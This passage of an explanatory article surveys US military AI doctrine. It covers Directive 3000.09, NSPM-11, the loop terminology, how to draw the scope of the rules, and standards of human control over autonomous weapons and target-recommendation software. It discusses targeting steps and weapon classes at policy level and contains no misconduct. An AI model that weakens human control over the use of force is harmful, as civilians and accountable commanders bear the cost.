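# Military AI doctrine: rules for human control and the allocation of resources

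## What a military AI doctrine is and the terms it uses

A military AI doctrine is the set of written rules by which a state decides what its armed forces may delegate to artificial intelligence, who stays in charge, and what money, people and computing power the work receives. Soldiers normally use the word "doctrine" more narrowly, to mean authoritative guidance on how a force fights and decides. The broader sense includes all the rules that bear on AI, from treaties to the checklists of single units.

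An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or plans but does not fire weapons. Armed forces already use decision support in war. *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* (NOTUS, June 2026) reports that models such as Anthropic's Claude help US troops identify likely targets. It also reports that this use came under scrutiny after US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school in Iran, reportedly because of outdated data.

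The United States has published the most detailed rules of any country, and in 2026 it was rewriting several of them.

### The layers of rules

Seven layers of rules apply to a US commander who wants to use AI in a strike. A lower layer can add restrictions but cannot remove those in a higher layer.

| Layer | Who issues it | How binding it is | How fast it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law of armed conflict | States, by treaty and settled practice | Binds every force; no national order excuses a breach | Years to decades |
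| Statute | Congress | Binds the president and the department | Usually yearly, in the defence authorization act |
| Presidential memorandum | The president | Binds executive agencies; outsiders cannot enforce it in court | One signature |
| Department directive | The secretary or deputy secretary of defense | Binds the whole department and nobody outside it | Years for a full reissue; days for a secretary's memo |
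| Joint doctrine | The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Commanders follow it except in exceptional circumstances | Every few years |
| Rules of engagement | The secretary of defense and operational commanders | Orders, with punishment for disobedience | Days or hours |
| Unit procedure | The unit's commander | Binds the unit | The same day |

The top layer, the law, contains little about AI. CNN reported that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal targeting decisions and their consequences, but places no explicit limits on where AI may be used in the "kill chain", the series of steps that leads to a strike. General duties still apply, such as distinguishing civilians from combatants. The law leaves it to the layers below to set out how commanders meet these duties when using AI.

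Congress has begun to fill the gap by legislating about the department's own policy. An enacted provision, listed in the AGORA database of AI laws as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, covers legal reviews for lethal autonomous weapons and notification of waivers under Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapons. Bills for the following year would go further. The Senate's draft, according to NOTUS, would forbid the military to use AI to decide on a nuclear launch, or to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", which the draft doesn't define. The House committee's version would order the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. A rule in statute is harder to undo than one in a directive,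 because the department can rewrite a directive by itself.

Directives also apply only within the department. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that Directive 3000.09 does not cover the Central Intelligence Agency, which has been actively involved in using armed drones. Within the department, a secretary's memorandum can change much faster than a directive. For example, Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replaced counter-drone guidance in November 2026, when he had only recently unveiled it.

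The layers can conflict, and an executive in a hurry will look for the lowest one with enough authority for its decision. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. A new command of that type needs a statute, and the project's leaders set a target of 1 October 2027 for its first operations. They also wrote that if Congress does not legislate, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

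Joint doctrine gives commanders more discretion than a directive does. *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual on targeting, describes its guidance in the preface as authoritative but lets commanders depart from it when "exceptional circumstances dictate otherwise". Rules of engagement, which set when, where and against whom a force may fire in a given operation, are orders and have no such general exception.

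Units sometimes develop procedures before doctrine covers them. An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, notes that published Australian doctrine does not yet state what standard a commander must meet when AI has drafted the strike recommendation, and discusses what officers should do until it does. *Beyond Targeting*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that the Pentagon's AI office collect the working methods of the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, where operators and software engineers develop targeting tools together, and spread them to other commands. Anyone drafting doctrine would therefore do well to find out first what units already do.

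### One strike, step by step

Suppose a surveillance drone is watching a road on which the enemy moves rocket launchers. The 2018 manual divides the process of finding and attacking a launcher into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, and assess. These steps form the execution stage of a longer planning cycle that starts with the commander's objectives, and they apply to both planned and unexpected targets.

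The find step begins when a sensor picks up something that might matter, in this example a long vehicle leaving a shed. Staff then classify the detection as a potential target, a matter for slower deliberate planning, an unknown that needs more watching, or not a target, in which case they discard it or add it to the no-strike list. Image-recognition software can do the first sorting on far more video than people could watch.

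In the fix step, more sensors are directed at the vehicle to confirm what it is and exactly where it is. This produces a "positive identification", which the manual defines as an identification drawn from observing and analysing the target's characteristics. It also produces an estimate of how long the launcher will stay vulnerable. Software can combine radar, signals and imagery into one judgement. Tracking then keeps the launcher in view until the strike has had its effect. If the track breaks, for example when the launcher passes under a bridge, staff probably have to repeat the fix. If an algorithm picks up a similar truck on the far side and nobody notices, the vehicle being tracked is no longer the one that was identified.

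Most of the decisions occur in the target step. Staff check that striking the launcher would comply with the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. They choose a weapon, estimate the harm to nearby civilians and property, clear other forces from the area, and submit an option to the person with authority to approve it. Decision-support software can rank the targets, match weapons to them, compute the damage estimate and draft the recommendation. The Joint Chiefs of Staff set a limit that predates these tools but applies well to them. Where a strike may harm civilians, nobody may settle the decision "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process".

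In the engage step, the commander's staff send the order to the aircraft or battery, which must receive and understand it. The staff keep checking the target's identity in case the situation changes. The weapon itself can use AI, in a seeker that picks out the launcher during the last seconds of flight. In the assess step, staff confirm the impact and make a first estimate of the damage. Software can compare images from before and after the strike. A commander may authorise a second shot if this early assessment shows a clear miss, so a software error can lead directly to another strike.

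The steps need not take long or involve many people. According to the manual, an aircraft with both sensors and weapons might complete every step from find to assess by itself, with "a much abbreviated coordination and approval process". In 2018 a crew flew that aircraft, either on board or remotely. If software made the crew's judgements instead, the same passage would describe something close to an autonomous weapon.

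### In, on and out of the loop

Three terms describe how much control a person has over a system's actions. With a human in the loop, the system cannot take an action until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can approve or stop the individual action. Retired Lieutenant General Ross Coffman told the military news site Task & Purpose that US adversaries are developing weapons that fire automatically when an AI sensor detects movement. Such a weapon would have a human out of the loop if nobody could intervene.

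The terms describe actions, so it is a mistake to apply them to whole systems. In the launcher example, the recognition software discards thousands of video frames an hour as uninteresting, and no one approves or reviews each rejection, so the human is out of the loop at the find step. An analyst who watches the automatic tracker and can correct it is on the loop. An officer who must approve the strike before it happens is in the loop. After release, if the missile has no link back to its operator, its seeker makes the final choice of aimpoint and the human is out of the loop again. A spokesman could truthfully say that this strike had a human in the loop, even though nobody could intervene at two of the steps. Directive 3000.09 also provides for systems with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, so an inspector cannot tell from a weapon's model how a unit is using it.

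Official statements often blur this. A Defense Department official told NOTUS in June 2026 that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", and that the department maintains this position in Directive 3000.09. The claim is hard to reconcile with the directive. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which the Center for Strategic and International Studies published before the 2023 reissue, noted that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in the department's policy and that the directive does not ban autonomous weapons. The 2023 text still gives senior officials a procedure for approving weapons that select and engage targets by themselves. The official's claim holds only if "in the loop" also covers the person who switched the weapon on, which would make the term much less useful.

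Some targeting steps may now be moving from in the loop to on the loop. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), citing Bloomberg's account of internal documents, reports that the Pentagon approved a revised targeting doctrine in April 2026 but did not publish it. Under the earlier rules, a human operator starts each action. Under the revision, AI would start certain steps while a human supervises. A defence official told Bloomberg that the department's AI tools do not autonomously select and strike targets, which is consistent with the revision if AI starts only the earlier steps. Outsiders cannot check which steps AI may start because the doctrine is unpublished.

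### Directive 3000.09 and NSPM-11

Deputy Secretary of Defense Ash Carter signed the first version of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) on 21 November 2012. A 2017 change only updated titles and references. Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks signed the current public version, *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which took effect on 25 January 2023. The directive's stated aim is to reduce the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", meaning attacks that nobody meant to make. To do this, it defines autonomous weapons, requires designs that leave room for human judgment over force, and requires senior officials' approval for certain weapons.

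The Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* attributed the 2023 reissue to the department's requirement to reissue directives within set periods and to a decade of changes in the world. Michael Horowitz, who led the rewrite, called it "not a major policy change" in remarks reported by Breaking Defense. The new text did, however, create a standing working group on autonomous weapons and call for technology that relevant personnel can audit and explain. Paul Scharre, annotating the text for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023), traced the second addition to the rise of deep learning after 2012, since neural networks are often hard to explain.

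President Donald Trump reopened the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaced an earlier memorandum on AI in national security and rests on four pillars:

- Adoption: agencies are to remove unnecessary barriers and give national security staff broad access to the most advanced models.
- Adaptation: they are to draw on commercial and open-source technology from a range of suppliers, and build their own where security or the mission demands it.
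- Assurance: the AI they adopt has to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and no company or adversary may be able to switch it off.
- Accountability: agencies may not use AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, and commanders and agency heads answer for compliance.

The accountability pillar concerns civil liberties and does not address who answers for a mistaken strike. The unclassified memorandum contains no standard for human judgment over force. Its closest term is controllability, defined as being able to monitor how a system runs and what results it produces, and to "take corrective action as needed". This is a fairly weak requirement, since a human on the loop satisfies it and, read literally, so does an officer who learns of a bad strike afterwards and has the software fixed. A Brookings Institution (2024) glossary, which US experts compiled for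 an unofficial dialogue with Chinese counterparts, defines the term more strictly, as the ability to understand, regulate and manage both how the system reaches its decisions and what it puts out.

Human control of weapons was therefore left to the directive. The president gave the department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, until 3 September 2026 (90 days) to update the directive and told it to review the directive every year after that. A classified annex to the memorandum was due by the same date.

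People disagreed about what the rewrite might do. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, feared that the department would move too fast, and argued that taking humans out of the decision makes it easier to kill and therefore to go to war. Horowitz, who had left government by then, was less worried. He told NOTUS that the 2023 text was written to adapt to new technology and that he trusted the military to want reliable weapons, though he also thought Congress should write the human role into law. A writer for Just Security wanted to tighten the definitions and leave the rest unchanged.

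Whether the department met its deadline is unclear. In mid-August, the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026) described the update as not yet done, and as of 5 December 2026 no published update is known. An unpublished one could exist, since the department approved its new targeting doctrine in April without publishing it. Until a replacement appears, the January 2023 text is the one to use, though readers should check for a newer version before relying on it. Yearly review would be a large change for a document whose first two versions were more than ten years apart. Even that may be too slow. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that new inventions can make an AI policy outdated within six months.

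### What a doctrine has to settle

A state that writes its own rules, at whichever layer, faces the same decisions:

1. Scope: which systems the rules cover, and whether software that only recommends targets comes under them.
2. Control: what a person must know and decide before a system uses force.
3. Operator capacity: how many systems or recommendations one person can handle in the time available, and with what training.
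4. Override: who can reject or stop what a system is doing, and what happens when the link or the software fails.
5. Approval: which tests, legal reviews and signatures a system needs before use, and which later changes send it back for another round.
6. Money and people: how much of each goes to buying AI, and how much to testing and supervising it.
7. Computing and models: where the chips and models come from, and what the force does if a supplier withdraws them.

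## Deciding which systems the rules cover

A doctrine's rules on human control, testing and approval apply only to the systems within its scope, so scope is the first thing to settle. The United States mostly decides scope by asking whether a system is a weapon and, if so, who picks its targets. This works fairly well for missiles and drones but badly for software that recommends targets or drafts plans. Much of the 2026 argument over rewriting Directive 3000.09 is about that software.

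### The three classes of weapon

The directive's current public text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sorts weapons by the operator's part in target selection. "Target selection" means identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement. The classes are:

- Semi-autonomous: once activated, the weapon "is intended to only engage" individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The nearest loop term is human in the loop.
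- Autonomous: once activated, the weapon "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". If nobody can stop it either, the human is out of the loop.
- Operator-supervised autonomous: an autonomous weapon whose design lets operators step in and end an engagement, even after a malfunction, "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This is roughly human on the loop.

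A weapon that an operator supervises and can stop is still an autonomous weapon, though this supervision can exempt some defensive weapons from the department's senior review.

The term "semi-autonomous" corresponds only loosely to "in the loop." A semi-autonomous weapon may track and identify targets, prioritize the selected ones, choose when to fire and steer itself to impact, provided the operator decides which targets to engage. An operator could select a tank and the software could fire a minute later without further approval, so the operator would be in the loop for the choice of target but not for the shot. A missile that locks on only after launch also counts as semi-autonomous if procedures make it likely that its seeker will detect only the chosen target when it switches on.

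A weapon's class also depends on how a force means to use it, because the test for an autonomous weapon concerns what it can do, but the test for a semi-autonomous one concerns what its users intend. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the American company Anduril's Altius drones. An Altius can carry out a whole mission by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final call on each target. On that account, design choice and operating procedure make the drone semi-autonomous. The directive requires commanders to get fresh approval before using a weapon outside its approved class, so the class is partly a commitment about how the weapon will be used.

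The term "specific target group" covers a particular formation of enemy tanks or a particular flight of aircraft, but not a general class of target or a particular model of tank. An operator who sends a munition against one formation has selected its targets. If the operator instead sends it against any tank of a given model, the munition selects the targets, which makes it autonomous.

### What the directive leaves out

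The directive does not apply to:

- cyberspace capabilities, whether autonomous or semi-autonomous
- unarmed platforms, with or without a crew
- unguided munitions
- munitions that an operator guides by hand, such as laser- or wire-guided ones
- mines
- unexploded ordnance
- autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems.

In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, Michael Horowitz, who led the 2023 rewrite, explained why the directive excludes cyber systems. He said that other policies govern them and that the department did not think a cyber requirement was necessary in this directive "at this time". He also believed that the 2012 version had already excluded them. His reasoning does not imply that cyber weapons are less dangerous, and it holds only if the other policies are adequate. A state that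 copies the exclusion without having equivalent cyber rules leaves those weapons with no rules on autonomy.

The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced in June, contains a narrower version of this exclusion, exempting only cyber capabilities "reasonably judged to be non-lethal in nature".

The directive gives no reasons for its other exclusions. Some are easy to guess, since an unguided shell does not select targets and a person steers a wire-guided missile. The exclusion of mines is harder to explain. A sea mine triggered by the sound of a certain kind of ship arguably meets the test for an autonomous weapon, and the directive leaves it out only because it excludes mines. The exclusion of unarmed platforms also leaves a gap, because a surveillance drone that mistakes a lorry for a rocket launcher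 can set off a strike without carrying a weapon.

### Software that chooses targets for a person to approve

Excluding systems that are not weapons has the largest effect, because it leaves out most decision-support systems. Suppose a program studies a week of drone video, lists forty buildings as likely command posts and ranks them, and an officer approves twelve. Because the program has fired nothing and the officer has selected the targets, the directive treats the strike as involving a bomb and perhaps a semi-autonomous guidance kit, and does not cover the program.

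Yet the program may have influenced the outcome more than the bomb did, because it affected which building was targeted, while the bomb's guidance kit affects whether the bomb lands a few metres from its aimpoint.

Whether the rules cover a piece of software can also depend on where it runs. The directive counts weapons that cue potential targets to their operators as semi-autonomous, so its requirements for testing and clear displays presumably apply to cueing software inside a drone's own control station. They probably do not apply if the same software runs at a headquarters and sends suggestions to many units.

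Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that planners now ask such software which targets to attack, what to attack them with, and how to put the strikes together. He said the older process needed many planners with different expertise, who checked one another's work. Software may consider the same factors, but it is almost impossible to see how it reached its answer.

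Military decision-support tools vary a great deal. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces them back to the 1970s, when they relied on hand-built decision trees, and describes the later move to systems that learn from data. One of its examples is MetaConstellation, a product of the software company Palantir, which combines satellite, radar, acoustic and social-media data and can alert users when conditions they have set are met. Another is the face-recognition system that Clearview AI has offered to Ukraine, whose overall reliability remains unclear. An error in MetaConstellation might put a vehicle in the wrong place, while the face-recognition system might name the wrong person. The paper advises stating which type of system, in which use, a rule covers, instead of making rules for "AI" in general.

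### Widening the definition or tightening it

In *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the definition should cover software. They say the directive's test has always been about function: a weapon is autonomous if it selects and engages targets, whatever its physical form. People nonetheless apply the test to the drone or the missile. Bondar and Mande would define an autonomous weapon system as any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, "whether embodied in a munition or running as the software that commands one".

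Bondar and Mande draw their evidence mainly from Ukraine, where drones fly roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides. Ukraine fields around 400 types of drone and coordinates them through software called Delta. A single strike by a small piloted drone still takes three to six people, which gives armies a strong reason to hand more of the coordination to software. Bondar and Mande expect such software to soon select and engage targets without a human in the loop. They also argue that the June memorandum, NSPM-11, supports their reading because it requires both AI systems and the munitions they direct to be controllable.

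The most serious of at least three objections is that the new definition keeps the words "without further intervention", so it would still exclude tools that send every recommendation to a person for approval. Most of the tools that prompted the debate work this way. CSIS also states that any agent whose actions can lead to a kill would be in scope. That is much wider than the proposed definition and could include software that routes ammunition, so a drafter would have to choose between the two.

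The boundaries of such a weapon would also be hard to identify. Bondar and Mande themselves describe the overlapping networks that the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps are building on top of or beside the Pentagon's Maven Smart System. If a linked kill chain is one weapon, it is unclear which service is responsible for it, or whether an update to one part produces a new weapon. The change may also be partly unnecessary. Software with the authority to send armed drones against targets of its own choosing arguably meets the existing test already, if the software and the drones count as a single system. A one-sentence clarification might be enough to cover that case.

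The Just Security article favors keeping the directive's present terms and clarifying them throughout. It argues that companies, legislators and militaries need a shared vocabulary, and that the directive's definitions have already entered public debate, including the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over fully autonomous weapons. It asks the department to state how tightly bounded a specific target group must be and where newer uses of AI fall.

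Its main example is a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the swarm may then attack them one by one, since a tank it finds may never have belonged to the formation the commander chose. The directive partly answers this by requiring a weapon to break off or request more input from the operator if it cannot complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended. But this only helps if the commander's intentions covered the formation breaking up.

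Tightening the definition would therefore help with the scattered tanks but not with the officer and the forty buildings, because no definition of a target group would cover software that is not part of a weapon. The article notes that AI now shapes decisions before anyone aims a weapon and says the update should reflect this, but it does not propose a class for such systems. As worded, neither proposal clearly covers a recommendation tool when a person makes the final decision.

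### Three ways to draw the scope

The directive sets its scope by weapon, which is easy to administer. A weapon has a programme office, a budget line and an inventory number, and its maker can usually tell before signing a contract whether the rules apply. This method also avoids arguments about what counts as AI, since the definition of an autonomous weapon does not mention AI. Its weakness is the gap described above.

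The House alternative would cover systems according to their function. The House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would direct the department to update its rules for autonomous weapons and for AI-enabled systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force. The text quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine lists operational planning, target development, weaponeering (matching weapons to targets) and engagement recommendation. The same rules would then apply to the same work wherever the software runs, without needing a new definition for each product.

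Clark called this a "big change". Retired Lieutenant General Bill Bender, a former chief information officer of the Air Force, thought that AI in target planning needs at least congressional oversight, but warned against constraining it unnecessarily. He expected the difficult part to be loosening restrictions in time as the tools improve. The wording is also a problem, because a weather forecast or a machine translation can materially influence a strike, and a rule covering every such tool would overwhelm the people who apply it. A drafter who chooses this approach needs to limit the rule to a list of specific functions.

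Scoping the rules by consequence means deciding which systems they cover by how much harm an error could do. This puts effort where mistakes would do the most harm, and it lets officials compare a missile and a software program on the same scale. But someone must estimate the harm in advance, and the office that wants the system has a reason to estimate low. The estimate also depends on the setting, since the same munition is much more dangerous to civilians in a city than in an empty desert.

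The Coons–Reed bill in the U.S. Senate shows how easily this approach can be drafted badly. It sorts weapons into two levels, depending on whether a failure would pose "little to no risk" or "moderate to high risk" to human life or safety. It uses a different test for AI capabilities, which reach the higher level if they use certain protected personal data or if their failure would severely affect the department's ability to carry out the mission. That test leaves out civilian deaths, although the bill lists preventing civilian harm as one purpose of the levels. The level also makes little difference, because every covered system goes through the same reviews and the only addition is a privacy assessment for higher-level AI capabilities.

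The bill also keeps the directive's exception for systems "that are not weapon systems". On one reading, this excludes the AI capabilities that the rest of the bill covers. These details matter beyond this bill because the Senate committee's defence bill largely tracks it, as Liang (2026) reported in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The House version is sparer and defers more to the Pentagon. In the summer of 2026, Liang was unsure whether the full Congress would pass the Senate text.

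### Four systems classified

The table applies each approach to four systems. The first column of answers follows the 2023 directive. The other two apply their approaches without the exceptions in the bills.

| System | By weapon | By function | By consequence of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's point-defence gun | In, as operator-supervised autonomous | In: it covers every step from find to engage | In, high: it could hit a friendly aircraft |
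| Loitering munition | In, as semi-autonomous or autonomous, depending on who picks the target | In: it engages, and in some modes also finds and selects | In, usually high, and highest near civilians |
| Target-recommendation tool | Out, unless it is part of a weapon | In, at the target step | In, high: a wrong target can kill civilians |
| Language-model planning agent | Out while it only drafts plans | In when it plans the use of force | Depends on the task and on what it may do unasked |

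The gun shoots down incoming missiles in seconds while the crew watches and can stop it. All three approaches cover it, though some exceptions apply. The directive exempts such a gun from senior review but still requires testing and a design that allows for human judgment. The U.S. Senate bill goes further, exempting from its policy and reviews all operator-supervised weapons that engage equipment, such as incoming missiles, to intercept time-critical or saturation attacks, however serious an error could be. A function-based rule that covered only "AI-enabled" systems could miss an older gun running on fixed rules, which is presumably why the House summary names autonomous weapons separately.

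A loitering munition circles until it has a target and then dives onto it. According to Just Security, operators largely piloted early versions of the American Switchblade 600 until the final dive, though the weapon could keep chasing a target after losing its link. Those versions count as semi-autonomous. Israel's Harpy has hunted enemy radars since the early 1990s, and a Harpy sent to attack whatever radar it finds is autonomous, because radars in general are not a specific target group. Outsiders often cannot tell which category a weapon falls into. After a 2021 United Nations report on Libya, some analysts concluded that the Turkish Kargu-2 drone had operated fully autonomously there, but its manufacturer disputed this. The consequence approach is less sensitive to the difference, since a wrong strike does the same harm whether a person or the weapon chose the target, but it requires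 a separate assessment of how likely a person is to catch the mistake.

The answers differ most on the recommendation tool. The directive doesn't cover it, the House language clearly does, and it is high-risk on any scale that accounts for civilian lives. Its level on the Coons–Reed scale would depend on how badly a failure would hurt the mission and whether it uses protected data. The CSIS definition would cover it only if it began sending drones to attack without human approval.

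A planning agent is software built on a language model that breaks a goal into steps and uses other programs to carry them out. The company Scale AI has promoted the idea as "agentic warfare", and Just Security found that it does not clearly fit any of the directive's classes. The question already matters in practice because the House Armed Services Committee supports the department's work on such agents for joint planning, including the Defense Innovation Unit's Project Thunderforge. One agent might both schedule fuel deliveries and draft a strike plan, so a single label for the product would be wrong for one of those tasks.

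The best solution is probably to combine the approaches. A list of functions would determine which systems are in scope, the likely harm from an error would determine how much scrutiny each one gets, and the directive's three classes would still apply to systems that can fire. The rules for a planning agent should depend on what it is permitted to do. An agent that may only draft a strike plan would come under the rules for decision support. If it were given authority to task armed drones, both it and the drones would come under the rules for autonomous weapons.

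## Writing the requirement for human control

For each system it covers, a doctrine has to state what a person must know and decide before the system uses force. The main candidate standards are "appropriate levels of human judgment", "meaningful human control" and "meaningful human command". They place the human decision at different points, and none is precise enough for a unit to follow without further rules.

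### Judgment, control and command

Directive 3000.09 sets the American standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." It requires designers to build weapons that let commanders and operators exercise that judgment and that operate within the commander's limits on time and area. Human Rights Watch welcomed the limit on area because the 2012 text had required only a limit on time. Commanders must use the weapons with appropriate care and within the law of war and the rules of engagement.

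The argument for this wording is that the right amount of human involvement varies. A ship's crew has no time to approve each shot at an incoming missile, but commanders can usually get a lawyer's advice before bombing a building in a city. "Judgment" can also be a better word than "control", because an operator who presses a button whenever a light turns green controls the weapon but exercises no judgment.

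Human Rights Watch objects that neither version of the directive makes clear what level of judgment is appropriate or who determines it. ARI, an American advocacy group, also calls the phrase undefined in its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), and wants Congress to fix this in the yearly defence bill. Small changes in wording can also matter, as the 2023 reissue showed. The 2012 text required procedures that "ensure" systems are robust enough to minimise failures, while the 2023 text calls for "sufficient confidence" that they are. The 2012 text also defined an unintended engagement as force that damages people or objects nobody meant to target. The 2023 text defines it as force "against" such people or objects. Human Rights Watch fears that the new definition leaves out damage to civilian infrastructure near a legitimate target, but a defence official said the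 change was meant to broaden the term.

The directive also does not require a human in the loop, although a defence official told NOTUS that it does. Officials can waive the senior review of an autonomous weapon in cases of urgent military need. The 2023 text still defines an operator as a person, so a person has to operate the weapon, but nobody has to approve each strike. A law that only copied the directive would not require a human in the loop either.

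According to Liu and Xu's *Human-controllable AI* (2025), the campaign group Article 36 introduced the term "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on British weapons. Under one definition they cite, people have this control when they can make informed choices in time to influence the system, and so achieve what they want or prevent harm. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tied the idea to moral responsibility. On their account, the mechanism that produces a decision must respond to reasons for and against the act, so a weapon that would attack an ambulance as readily as a tank would not qualify. Someone must also own that mechanism.

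This standard requires more of a designer. The operator must be able to understand how the system reaches its decisions and to intervene effectively, and investigators must be able to trace a decision back to a person. The commander must be able to use these features and must answer for the result. Human Rights Watch would ban weapons that by their nature select and engage targets without meaningful human control, as well as all autonomous weapons that target people.

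Its best argument is that "control" covers both the mental judgment and the physical act needed to prevent harm. If an officer realises while a weapon is in flight that the target is a bus, that good judgment can prevent harm only if the officer can also stop the weapon.

However, the term is no clearer than the American one. Liu and Xu, who favour it, acknowledge that it has no universally agreed definition and no place yet in international humanitarian law. Many soldiers also object that approving every strike is too slow. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that the concept assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them. This criticism applies mainly to the strictest reading of the term. Liu and Xu say meaningful control does not require constant, direct operation, as long as responsibility stays clear. A commander might achieve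 it by setting narrow limits in advance and keeping the ability to stop the weapon.

Hepworth and colleagues propose "meaningful human command" as an alternative. It builds on mission command, in which a leader states an operation's purpose, limits and acceptable risk, and subordinates decide how to carry it out. The Prussian Army developed this approach about 150 years ago, and NATO has adopted it as its overall philosophy of command. The commander states the intent, assigns roles, sets rules and constraints, and monitors progress. This implies that the designer must build a machine that can take in the commander's intent and stay within it.

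This standard is attractive because Western officers already train in mission command, and because it still works when one soldier directs many robots. But mission command depends on trust and shared understanding between people, and Hepworth and colleagues themselves answer "Yes and No" when they assess whether machines can meet several of its principles. Software may not notice, as a lieutenant might, that an order no longer fits the situation, and it cannot face a court martial for a reckless decision. This is also the most permissive of the standards, since a commander could satisfy it without seeing an individual target.

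### Approval at the moment of firing

Elise Annett and James Giordano, researchers at the US National Defense University, argue in Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control* that just before a weapon fires is far too late for the human decision. By then software may have positioned forces and ranked targets, so the person is choosing among options that algorithms have already narrowed. But requiring approval at every earlier step would give up the speed that makes AI attractive.

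They would instead build the commander's intent into the software beforehand, which they describe with three functions. A(f) represents the system's own behaviour, sorted by how quickly each part changes. Objectives and policy limits change slowly, while reactions to a new threat change fast. A weighting function, W(f), strengthens or weakens each part according to the mission's priorities and the acceptable risk. Applying W(f) to A(f) gives S(f), the system's resulting behaviour. Humans would exercise their authority mostly by setting the weights. Near a town, for example, a commander might choose weights that weaken quick reactions and keep the system to its original plan.

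Annett and Giordano report no trial of this scheme and do not explain how to turn an order into weights. Weights also suit preferences better than prohibitions. A rule against striking a working hospital should hold however valuable the target next door is, so it would have to be one of the fixed constraints they also want in the software.

Their diagnosis is more convincing than their remedy, as the American strike on the Iranian girls' school illustrates. In *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) relay the technology scholar Kevin Baker's argument that old information led the Maven Smart System to the school, which had stopped being part of a Revolutionary Guard compound by 2016. If he is right, an officer asked for last-second approval would have seen a plausible military target. Encoded intent would not have helped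 either, because software that correctly followed an order to strike military sites would have picked the same building. Someone needed to check the site against recent information before it was added to the strike list.

An officer giving final approval can still catch problems that nobody foresaw when encoding the intent, such as a tank formation that scatters among houses. The officer can also refuse every option on the screen. The sensible course is to keep final approval wherever there is time for it, and to add human decisions earlier, when staff build the target list and when the commander sets the weapon's limits.

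### Terms that an inspector can check

Whichever standard a state adopts, its doctrine must translate the phrase into testable limits. The directive names time and area. The Coons–Reed bill in the U.S. Senate includes both and also requires the design to account for risks to "nontargets". Neither text sets figures, and an inspector can check a weapon against a commander's intentions only if the commander has written them down.

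Suppose a commander wants to use a loitering munition against the rocket launchers from the earlier example. The order could specify six things. The figures here are illustrative.

| Term | Possible wording | One way to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Target types | Wheeled rocket launchers on an attached list; never people | Show it buses and fuel lorries of similar shape and count the wrong selections |
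| Area | Inside a mapped boundary | Jam its satellite navigation near the edge |
| Duration | 30 minutes after release | Present the first valid target in minute 31 |
| Number of engagements | Two for the whole group of munitions | Present five valid targets |
| Presence of civilians | No attack if it detects people nearby or cannot see the ground around the target | Add pedestrians, then smoke |
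| Decision-maker | The holder of a stated post, whose name goes in the log | Pick strikes from the log and ask who approved them and on what evidence |

A weapon that passes these tests stays within its limits, but the limits may still be too broad. A weapon that stays inside a boundary drawn around a whole city would pass. The doctrine should also cap what each rank may authorise, so that a larger area or a longer period needs approval from a more senior officer.

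The civilian term is the hardest to write. The legal test is whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, and a sensor cannot measure that. The Joint Chiefs' targeting manual also bars US staff from settling the question by a purely numeric process. The term works best as a trigger that makes the weapon return the decision to an officer if it detects people.

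### Phase, tempo and the role of the AI

One set of limits will not suit every task. The Australian Army article in The Cove proposes that defence departments publish a matrix with a separate rule for each situation. It has three dimensions:

- Targeting phase: intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance; target development; target acquisition; target engagement; effects assessment.
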